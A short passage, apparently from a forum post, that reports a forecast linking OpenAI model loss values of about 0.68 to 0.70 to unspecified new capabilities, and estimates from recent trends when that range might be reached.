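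In a forecast quoted by Davidmanheim, Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 by November 2026. At the recent rate, the loss would enter that range after about two and a half months and leave it after four. At the rate before February 2026, it would take about a year and a half to enter it.
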